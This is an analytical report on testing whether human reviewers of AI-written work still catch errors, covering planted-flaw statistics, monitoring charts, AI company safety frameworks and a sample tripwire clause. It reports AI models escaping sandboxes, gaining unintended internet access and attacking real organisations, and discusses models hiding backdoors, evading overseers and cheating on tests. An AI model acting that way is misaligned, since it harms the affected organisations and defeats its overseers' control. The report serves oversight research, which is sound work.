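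Verdicts from the same reviewer are also related, because she brings the same skill to each. This matters if the developer wants to generalise from a few reviewers to a large pool. If three people check 100 different flaws each, the developer has 300 verdicts but a sample of only three reviewers. This matters less if those three are the whole team.

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are. A common remedy is to average the verdicts on each flaw and calculate the uncertainty from those averages, but this and similar corrections are unreliable when there are few flaws. *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to test models for cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups of related results. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to give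 false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

### Monitoring continuously

A developer that repeats a test at the 5% significance level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes. A single large yearly test avoids this, but a decline could go unnoticed for months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, handles both problems by keeping a running score that rises with each miss and falls with each catch.

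The size of each step depends on how much more likely the result is under a decline than under normal performance. If the normal detection rate is 90% and the developer wants to notice a fall to 75%, a miss adds ln(0.25/0.10), about 0.92, and a catch adds ln(0.75/0.90), about −0.18. A miss counts about five times as much as a catch, so a simple version adds 5 points for a miss and subtracts 1 for a catch. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of catches could push it low enough to hide a later decline. The chart signals when the score reaches a fixed limit. With a limit of 15, three misses in a row are enough, as are four misses with up to five catches among them.

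The limit controls the trade-off between false alarms and delay. The table gives the average number of planted flaws before a signal, starting from a score of zero.

| Limit | Detection stays at 90% (false alarm) | Detection falls to 75% | Detection falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 14 | 33 |
| 15 | 250 | 23 | 75 |
| 20 | 690 | 33 | 140 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 makes false alarms almost ten times rarer and a little more than doubles the delay in noticing a fall to 75%. With a limit of 15, the team that sees 1.2 planted flaws a day would get a false alarm about every ten months and notice that fall in about four weeks. These are averages, and an unlucky developer could wait much longer.

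Hospitals already monitor doctors in this way. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* describes a chart for senior physicians who collect eggs for fertility treatment. The chart's limit was chosen so that an adequate doctor had a 1.7% chance of being declared inadequate. Such a percentage is meaningful only for a stated number of procedures, because any adequate doctor will eventually trigger a false alarm if the chart runs long enough.

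A sequential test is better suited to a single decision, such as whether to keep using a review process for a new model. It adds up the same points, but the score can go below zero, and the test stops when the score reaches either of two limits. On the simple scale, a score of about +15 means that detection has probably fallen to 75%, and about −9 means that it is probably still 90%. The error rates are roughly the same as in the test with 33 flaws, but the sequential test typically needs only 20 to 25. It can stop sooner when the results are clear, but takes longer when they are mixed.

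Both methods need a good estimate of the normal rate. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used four years of hospital records to estimate the normal rate of newborns in poor condition, then monitored the fifth year against it. They designed their chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a poor result. For reviewers who normally miss 10% of flaws, the same rise in the odds of a miss would lower detection from 90% to about 86%. They also kept separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers.

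### Splitting the results

For the same reason, a developer should keep separate results for easy and hard flaws. The table shows reviewers who get slightly better at finding easy flaws and much worse at finding hard ones.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws caught, of 800 | 760 (95%) | 790 (99%) |
| Hard flaws caught, of 200 | 140 (70%) | 110 (55%) |
| All flaws caught, of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

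This could easily happen if reviewers get an AI helper that reliably points out simple bugs and leads them to read less closely. No overall test, however large, would detect the change. In the audit of stroke models, the only flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the eight reversed risk factors. One flaw can't establish a pattern, but a developer that planted only large reversals would have measured a perfect score.

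The subject of the work and the model version matter too. A team may check interface code well and cryptography badly. If testers pool flaws based on an old model's mistakes with flaws based on a new one's, good results on the familiar flaws can hide poor results on the new ones. Bowyer and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark's large total does not justify statistics meant for large samples if the benchmark consists of small, dissimilar parts.

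Checking for a decline in each group separately takes many more flaws. Three levels of difficulty, four subjects and two model versions make 24 groups, so 33 flaws in each come to about 800. If every group has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 71%. *evalci* offers standard corrections for this, such as Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 24, which roughly doubles the number of flaws needed, to about 1,600 in total.

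Few developers have the resources for that. A more practical plan is to choose in advance the two or three groups where a missed error would do the most harm, plant enough flaws to monitor those groups properly, and treat results from the others as hints to follow up.

### Forecasting when checking will fail

All these methods reveal a decline only after it has begun. If detection falls steadily as models become more capable, a developer might be able to predict when it will become too low. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using AI models as both the overseers and the overseen.

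They had models compete in four games. In one, a model hid a backdoor in a program and an overseer tried to spot it. In another, an overseer judged a debate between two models. The others were Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. From the results, the researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, for overseeing and for evading oversight. The chance that the overseer wins is

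1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In their proposed curve, skill at a game is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises linearly with capability, and becomes flat again once further capability no longer helps.

The slopes differed a lot between games. In the debates, overseers improved with capability and debaters didn't, which favours oversight. In the backdoor game, capability helped the attacker much more than the overseer, but this was because stronger models produced working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones from weaker models.

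Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the overseer. They allowed chains in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, and chose the best number of steps. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

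These numbers shouldn't be applied to human reviewers, because the researchers told the models to deceive and note that the backdoors were often obvious to people. The method may still be useful. A developer could measure how often its reviewers catch errors made by each successive model and plot the results against a general capability score. The developer would need to use natural errors, or flaws that each model wrote, because people's ability to find the same hand-written bugs may not change when a new model arrives.

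If the reviewers' skill stays the same, the Elo formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of detection falls in a straight line while the models' skill at evasion is rising. If reviewers catch 90% of one model's errors and 80% of those of a model 50 points stronger, the odds have fallen from 9 to 4. The line then predicts 64% after another 50 points and 50% at about 135 points above the first model. A straight line through the percentages would instead predict 70% and 200 points. Two results can't show which curve is right, and neither curve allows for a plateau.

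Sampling error makes the forecast more uncertain. If each of the two rates comes from 50 flaws, the data are compatible with no decline. With 500 flaws each, and assuming the Elo curve is right, the detection rate would fall to 50% somewhere between about 100 and 220 points above the first model. More model versions would narrow the range, but a developer has only a few comparable ones, and slopes vary so much between games that a developer can't safely use one measured on another kind of work. A forecast like this could help a developer decide when to test more often, but it is too uncertain to replace the tests.

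## Do published safety plans say when human checking has failed?

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The thresholds in these frameworks usually concern the model. A threshold on human checking would require the developer to act when its reviewers start missing more errors, even if the model had gained no new dangerous ability.

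Anthropic's current policy and public roadmap contain no threshold for deciding that human checking has failed. OpenAI comes closer by evaluating how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour, but other AI systems do much of that monitoring.

### What obliges Anthropic to act

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in version 3.4, lists four thresholds. Two concern help with making chemical or biological weapons. A third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth, for automated research, is the most precise. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

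The sabotage threshold depends on human checking but doesn't include a measure of how well that checking works. Anthropic recommends that developers show their models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which it says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Whether anyone notices depends on the reviewers as well as the model. If reviewers went from catching 80% of sabotage attempts in code to catching 40%, three times as many would get through, even with the same model. The policy names code review as a likely safeguard but sets no minimum for how much it has to catch.

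The table lists the policy's clearest triggers for outside review or delay. "Highly capable" means past the automated research threshold, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps oversee the company.

| Trigger | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|
| A risk report covers a highly capable model, and redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions | Obtain at least one full outside review |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust requests an outside review | Obtain one, which may be private |
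| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

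So if Anthropic discovered that its code reviewers miss most planted bugs, that discovery would not by itself trigger any of these obligations. The company might still delay a model, since it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

A weaker obligation might apply. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and discusses how effective they are. It then has to follow that description or report noteworthy deviations. If a report listed a monthly planted-flaw test as a safeguard, Anthropic could still drop the test, but it would have to report the change.

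### A test of the audit that lost its deadline

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. In May 2026, one goal, due on October 1, was to validate its alignment assessments, which look for harmful tendencies in a model, on intentionally misaligned models. This tests the audit with planted flaws, as in the test where a human auditor identified three saboteurs. The published goal had no minimum number of misaligned models for the assessments to catch, and no stated consequence if they missed them.

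In October, Anthropic retired this goal in its current form while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. It said it had tested its alignment arguments on such models, but less extensively than intended.

In the same update, Anthropic describes checking a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later re-run on another sample flagged nothing.

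As with the two-reviewer estimate, this is reassuring only if the new check and the existing reviews tend to miss different things. Anthropic could test this by planting some examples that conflict with the constitution and seeing whether either check finds them.

One roadmap goal did involve a measured comparison with people. Anthropic wanted its internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) to outperform the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding ways around those safeguards. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

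The comparison tested people as attackers, so it is weak evidence of how well they review AI output. Anthropic also judged its own success. Still, a company that can set a test against human performance and publish the result could also test its reviewers and publish how they did.

Other goals would have AI do more of the checking. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, and to use AI to analyze comprehensive records of its own development work. People would then review fewer cases directly and rely more on AI to choose which ones they see.

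### Risk reports that depend on people noticing

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. Both scenarios refer to how closely people are involved, but heavy involvement gives little protection if reviewers have stopped catching errors.

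In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. In the August report, it raised its misalignment rating to low because of increased uncertainty, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company argues in part that it would probably detect and limit many harmful actions before they became catastrophic.

Recent events give some reason to doubt this. During tests in 2026, Claude models had internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended, and in a few cases they attacked real organisations. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

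According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since a later routine check might have found them. The company found them by going back through transcripts it already had, so it probably missed them earlier because it hadn't looked, not because it couldn't have detected them. A transcript with a planted breach could have tested in April whether the company's checks would catch one.

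Tests of the monitoring system have also been narrower than readers might assume. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Testing one component can miss errors that escape at another step. If an automated monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and the people who read its alerts respond correctly to 70% of those, the system stops only 63% of harmful actions.

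A safeguard can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that the company disclosed in the August report. The filters were automated, but regular tests with a planted request would have revealed the gap much sooner, and would do the same for a gap in human review.

### Outside reviewers and what they check

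METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, with access to unredacted text and other materials. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and another review covers a version shared in March. In both, METR assessed whether the report gave adequate information and how rigorous its analysis was. It thought the evidence was generally clearly represented, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

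Outside review is useful because a reviewer can notice when a conclusion goes further than its evidence. But they can't learn from a report, even an unredacted one, how many errors the company's own reviewers miss unless somebody has tested those reviewers. A favourable outside review of the report's argument is therefore weak evidence that the company's reviewers catch errors.

Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have experience with evaluations of dangerous AI and to have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. But it requires outside review only in the cases listed in the table, and thezvi notes that the trust had not requested an outside review for the August report.

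Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The audit does not cover outcomes, so an auditor could confirm that the company published its reports on time and shared them with the right people even if the share of errors its code reviewers caught had fallen by half.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks frontier capabilities, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, that create new risks of severe harm. When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

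These rules may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In July, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies parts of OpenAI's approach to specific regulatory obligations and covers loss of control, incident response and advice from outside experts.

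OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a process closer to measuring oversight. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

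During training and before deployment, OpenAI evaluates a model's monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability is similar to a detection rate, but it mainly measures how much evidence the model leaves for a monitor to find. Even when a model is easy to monitor, a person who sees only a few alerts a week may still dismiss an important one.

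OpenAI's leaders have proposed giving monitorability a larger role. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would have to show adequate safeguards, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. OpenAI links this focus to its finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

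Such a rule would link further progress to the state of oversight, so it would be much closer to a tripwire on checking than a capability threshold is. But it is only a proposal, and it doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. It also relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, which come from its internal code.

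### Fast alerts and correct verdicts

OpenAI has published some measurements that include people. In its expanded monitoring system, small classifiers look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and AI agents investigate full transcripts. The system then alerts human responders to problems that may need intervention. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through this system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

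The replay is a planted-flaw test with a single flaw, which OpenAI knew about when it expanded the system. Missing that flaw would have been alarming, but catching it is little evidence that the system would catch attacks that look different.

A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. This shows that someone was paying attention, but not how often responders reach the right verdict or how many harmless alerts they have to read.

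False alarms could make responders much more likely to miss real problems. Suppose a monitor examines 100,000 sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Responders would then see about 100 false alarms for each real problem. When real problems are this rare, the low-prevalence effect makes people reluctant to report what they are looking for. Measuring response times would not show whether this was happening, but testing responders with a few dangerous sessions planted among the usual alerts would.

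### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability levels. In the February 2025 version, a model would reach the higher of two "instrumental reasoning" levels if its stealth and awareness of its situation meant that the company couldn't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control, even while the company monitored its outputs.

This allows for monitoring becoming insufficient. But the level is defined by what the model can hide, so it's a poor way to detect that reviewers are getting worse. A tired or hurried team can start to miss obvious errors while the model's ability to hide things stays the same.

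### Why developers avoid fixed thresholds

Anthropic gives several reasons for its flexible wording. It says that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Its early policy required evaluations every three months, which the company found pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also came to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

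Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. When it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out that the model had reached an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

These reasons are weaker for human reviewers, because a developer can count how many planted flaws its reviewers found last month without predicting what a future model could do. The developer would still need to update the set of flaws, since they go out of date.

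Competition is a separate reason. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company now argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, but a much weaker one against a smaller response such as adding reviewers.

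Flexibility also makes commitments easier to abandon. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the blogger thezvi expects its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. Thezvi also expects developers would act on an obviously risky model that had technically crossed no threshold, and thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have made good release decisions so far. If that's right, the current system depends heavily on the judgement of the people in charge. Their judgement is least useful when human checking gets worse, because the figures they normally see can look normal throughout.

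Other assessments find a more general lack of measurable commitments. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and gave scores from 8% to 35%. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development. METR's comparison of published frameworks found that thresholds on model capabilities were common.

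Critics have also objected that OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement lacks a measurable indicator. A model reaches the "High" level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether a model had met that standard.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

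These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most of the checking inside an AI company, such as rating answers for training or reviewing its own code, wouldn't normally count as a high-risk use.

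Article 14 doesn't require a measured detection rate, but Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's own accuracy. A buyer may know that a system is wrong 5% of the time without knowing how many of those errors its staff will catch. Staff who catch 80% of them will miss errors in 1% of all outputs, while staff who catch 20% will miss errors in 4%. A regulator could still ask for a detection rate as evidence that people can oversee the system effectively, but Article 14 sets no minimum rate.

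The most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of false matches will get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because the same poor image misleads both, about 17% will. An organisation could follow the rule exactly in either case, so it would need to test its reviewers to find out which figure is closer.

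## Which tests could serve as tripwires, and how would the clause read?

A developer could commit to acting when human review is failing by adding a tripwire to its safety plan, with the threshold and the action fixed in advance. Thresholds in existing plans mostly concern models, so a threshold for reviewers needs a somewhat different design.

### From model capabilities to reviewers

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind tripwires. AI companies had already begun to publish thresholds, with little explanation of how they chose them. A tripwire is a capability that a model should have only if certain protections are in place. The developer commits to delaying the model if they aren't.

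Karnofsky proposes six tripwire capabilities, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. He looked for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars in damage, and would need protections that are hard to put in place. He describes the list as a sketch and does not address enforcement. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

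All six tripwires apply to models rather than reviewers. Karnofsky suggests pairing each with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle, and using simpler tests in the meantime. A poor score on an easy test is reassuring for a model, because one that can't answer basic questions about weapons would surely fail the hardest test too. For reviewers, a poor score on an easy test is alarming and a good one proves little, so a tripwire on reviewers needs realistically difficult flaws from the start.

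Reviewers can also get worse in a busy quarter and recover in the next, whereas a model that has gained a capability tends to keep it. Developers would therefore have to test reviewers repeatedly and decide in advance what counts as recovery.

Karnofsky reserves these commitments for risks that are hard to reduce, because a company can deal with an easily reduced risk when it appears. A commitment is still useful here, even though adding reviewers is fairly easy, because a company won't add them if it doesn't know that errors are escaping. The promise to measure is therefore at least as important as the promise to act. Karnofsky also sets a high bar for damage, which is a good reason to limit the tripwire to work where an escaped error could do serious harm, such as security code, safety audits and training data.

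*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to connect the two kinds of tripwire. It distinguishes indicators of risk, such as a model's score on dangerous tasks, from indicators of how well a protection works. When a model passes a risk threshold, the matching protection must reach its own threshold, and development stops until it does. A minimum detection rate for reviewers would be a protection threshold, and it could rise as models become more dangerous.

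The closest published proposal to a tripwire on reviewers is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned. It advises organisations to set a maximum review load per person and to track figures such as the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. But the paper sets no minimum for the share of planted errors caught, so reviewers could stay within their load limit and miss most errors without anyone having to act.

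*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed legal framework for AI agents, has a similar gap. When there are too many requests for human approval, the framework narrows the agent's scope or adds a second approver, but it doesn't cover how well people evaluate those requests.

### What the clause has to specify

A tripwire on reviewers needs seven parts:

- a measure, such as the detection rate for planted flaws, because "effective oversight" is too vague to trigger anything;
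- the work and reviewers it covers, including which model produces the work;
- a threshold that takes account of sampling error;
- a testing schedule, with a date after which a missing result counts as a failure;
- a tester who doesn't report to the managers of the reviewers;
- an action, with a deadline and a person who has the authority to carry it out;
- a condition for lifting the action.

The model matters because systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

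Much of this structure already exists for models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies with conditions for halting development, a schedule of evaluations, and plans to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

Two of OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show why the clause should specify what would lift a pause. OpenAI kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it had moved them to systems that met a new security standard, and an engineer can check whether a system meets that standard. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, but that statement doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. For a pause triggered by reviewers' test results, the developer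 can require them to pass a new test before lifting it.

### Comparing the four tests

| | Planted flaws | Assisted and unassisted raters | Time to verify | Delayed ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Weeks to months | Months | Days, or before a model's release | Weeks for expert rechecks, up to years for incidents |
| Cost | High, since someone must write, vet and remove each flaw | High, since some work goes without AI help | Low once the developer has measured the time needed | High for rechecks, low for incidents |
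| Ambiguity | Low if the flaws stay equally difficult | High, since a gap can widen for good or bad reasons | High, since better tools also save time | Moderate, since the later evidence can be wrong |
| Ease of gaming | Moderate: use easy flaws or warn reviewers | Moderate: pick unusual people for the unassisted group | Very easy: leave a window open | Moderate: choose which verdicts to recheck |
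| Errors it can't see | Kinds that nobody thought to plant | Those that both groups miss | Those that reviewers lack the knowledge to find | Those that never surface and that no expert recognises |

Planted flaws are the best choice for the binding threshold because testers know the right answer to every item and a large team can produce a result each quarter. If the flaws are no harder than before, a substantial fall in detection has few explanations other than weaker oversight.

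The other tests can help developers decide when to test and what to repair. Too little reviewing time is an early warning, and developers should respond by planting more flaws, but it's too ambiguous to justify stopping work by itself.

The unassisted group helps with diagnosis, because it shows whether detection has fallen for everyone or only for reviewers who use an AI helper.

Delayed ground truth shows whether the planted flaws are realistic. If reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws but expert rechecks suggest they catch only 60% of natural errors, the developer needs harder flaws or a higher threshold.

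One could reasonably argue for making the expert rechecks binding instead, since natural errors are what everyone cares about. But rechecks give imprecise estimates. In the earlier example, rechecking 90 approvals narrowed the detection rate only to between 33% and 62%, and a developer would need far more rechecks to show that the rate exceeded 80%. Where experts can settle each case in a few minutes, rechecks may well be the better binding measure.

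A binding measure also gives managers a reason to raise the score without improving the checking. They might train reviewers on the kinds of flaw that testers usually plant. Rechecks would reveal the widening gap between catch rates for planted and natural errors, but perhaps a year late. I would still base the clause on planted flaws for most work, because testers can estimate how unrealistic the flaws are and correct for it.

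### A sample clause

The figures in this clause are illustrative, especially the 80%.

> 1. This clause covers everyone who approves AI-written changes to the company's security and model-training code.
> 2. Each quarter, an outside tester plants documented flaws in no more than one in 75 of the outputs in these reviewers' ordinary queue. The tester uses each flaw only once, includes some that have escaped review before, and removes them all before release.
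> 3. The tester records a catch only if the reviewer rejects the change and identifies the flaw.
> 4. The reviewers pass if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for their detection rate exceeds 80%, and if they wrongly reject no more than 10% of a sample of changes already vetted as sound.
> 5. If they fail, or if the tester has not reported within ten working days of the quarter's end, the company must act by the next working day. It must require a second, independent approval for every covered change, and stop training models on any verdicts these reviewers have given since their last pass.
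> 6. These measures end when the original reviewers pass a new test, scored without the second approver. If they have not passed within two quarters, the company must stop using the model to write covered code.
> 7. After every test, the tester publishes how many flaws it planted and how many the reviewers caught. The company may not weaken this clause while the measures are in force.

Under the fourth paragraph, reviewers who catch 90 of 100 flaws pass, because the lower end of the interval is about 83%. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 have the same 90% score but fail, because the lower end is about 79%. A developer can't pass by testing very little, because even a perfect score fails with 15 flaws or fewer.

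The table shows what reviewers need to pass, and how often they would do so if their true detection rate were 90% or 80%.

| Planted flaws | Catches needed | Chance of passing at 90% | Chance of passing at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12% | 1% |
| 50 | 46 | 43% | 2% |
| 100 | 88 | 80% | 3% |
| 200 | 172 | 97% | 2% |

Larger tests mainly help good reviewers, so a developer that trusts its reviewers has a reason to pay for them. With 100 flaws a quarter, reviewers who steadily catch 90% would have a 59% chance of failing at least once a year. With 200, that chance falls to about 11%.

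The twelve reviewers in the earlier example check about 15,000 outputs a quarter, so the limit of one in 75 allows 200 planted flaws. If they catch 181 in the first quarter, the lower end of the interval is about 86%, and they pass. Suppose a new model then arrives and they catch 166 the next quarter. Their score of 83% is still above the floor, but the lower end of the interval is about 77%, which is below it, so the tripwire goes off.

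A team of three that checks a quarter as many outputs could plant only 50 flaws under the same limit. It could either combine a year's results, which would make the warning come much later, or accept that good reviewers will often fail the test.

Publishing every result prevents a developer from repeating the test until its reviewers get lucky. Reviewers who catch only 80% of flaws have about a 2% chance of passing one test of 200 flaws. If the developer could run 20 such tests in private and report only the best result, it would have about a 30% chance of being able to report a pass.

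### How high should the floor be?

A developer should work backwards from the harm that escaped errors could do. Let E be the number of errors a year that would cause serious harm if nobody stopped them, and s the share of missed errors that other safeguards stop. If the developer will tolerate at most T serious incidents a year, then

minimum detection rate = 1 − T / (E × (1 − s))

The twelve reviewers check about 60,000 outputs in a working year. If 2% are wrong and one error in a hundred is serious, E is 12 serious errors a year. At a detection rate of 80%, reviewers would miss 2.4 of them. If the developer will tolerate only one every two years, T is 0.5, and without other safeguards the floor must be about 96%. If other safeguards stop half of what reviewers miss, a floor of about 92% is enough.

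A higher minimum detection rate takes more testing to verify. To show a rate above 96%, reviewers would have to catch more than 90 planted flaws without missing any.

The calculation also assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch natural errors only three quarters as often, a perfect score on planted errors would imply that they catch 75% of natural ones, so no score on planted errors could show that they meet a 96% target. The developer would then have to give the model less dangerous work or strengthen its other safeguards.

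Someone also has to decide how many serious incidents are tolerable. Campos and colleagues note that a regulator decides this in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set limits for AI through democratic processes, and developers to state their own limits until then. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that deciding on acceptable trade-offs requires public discussion. A company that simply picks 80% has still accepted some number of serious incidents, but outsiders can't tell how many.

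### What to do after a failure

The right action depends on why reviewers are missing errors, and the company may not know the reason when the tripwire goes off. The sample clause therefore begins with measures that limit the damage whatever the cause.

As with the EU's rule on face matches, a second approval helps most if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. But it doubles the reviewing work, so a company that doesn't slow its output or hire more reviewers may end up with two hurried reviews instead of one.

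Slowing the model's output helps when reviewers lack time. Cutting 720 outputs a day to 240 would give the twelve reviewers 18 minutes for each output instead of 6. Slowing the output does little to catch errors that reviewers wouldn't recognise even with an hour for each one.

For those errors, the company can narrow the model's tasks. If reviewers catch 95% of faults in interface code but only 50% in cryptography, the company can stop using the model for cryptography until it has hired reviewers who understand the subject.

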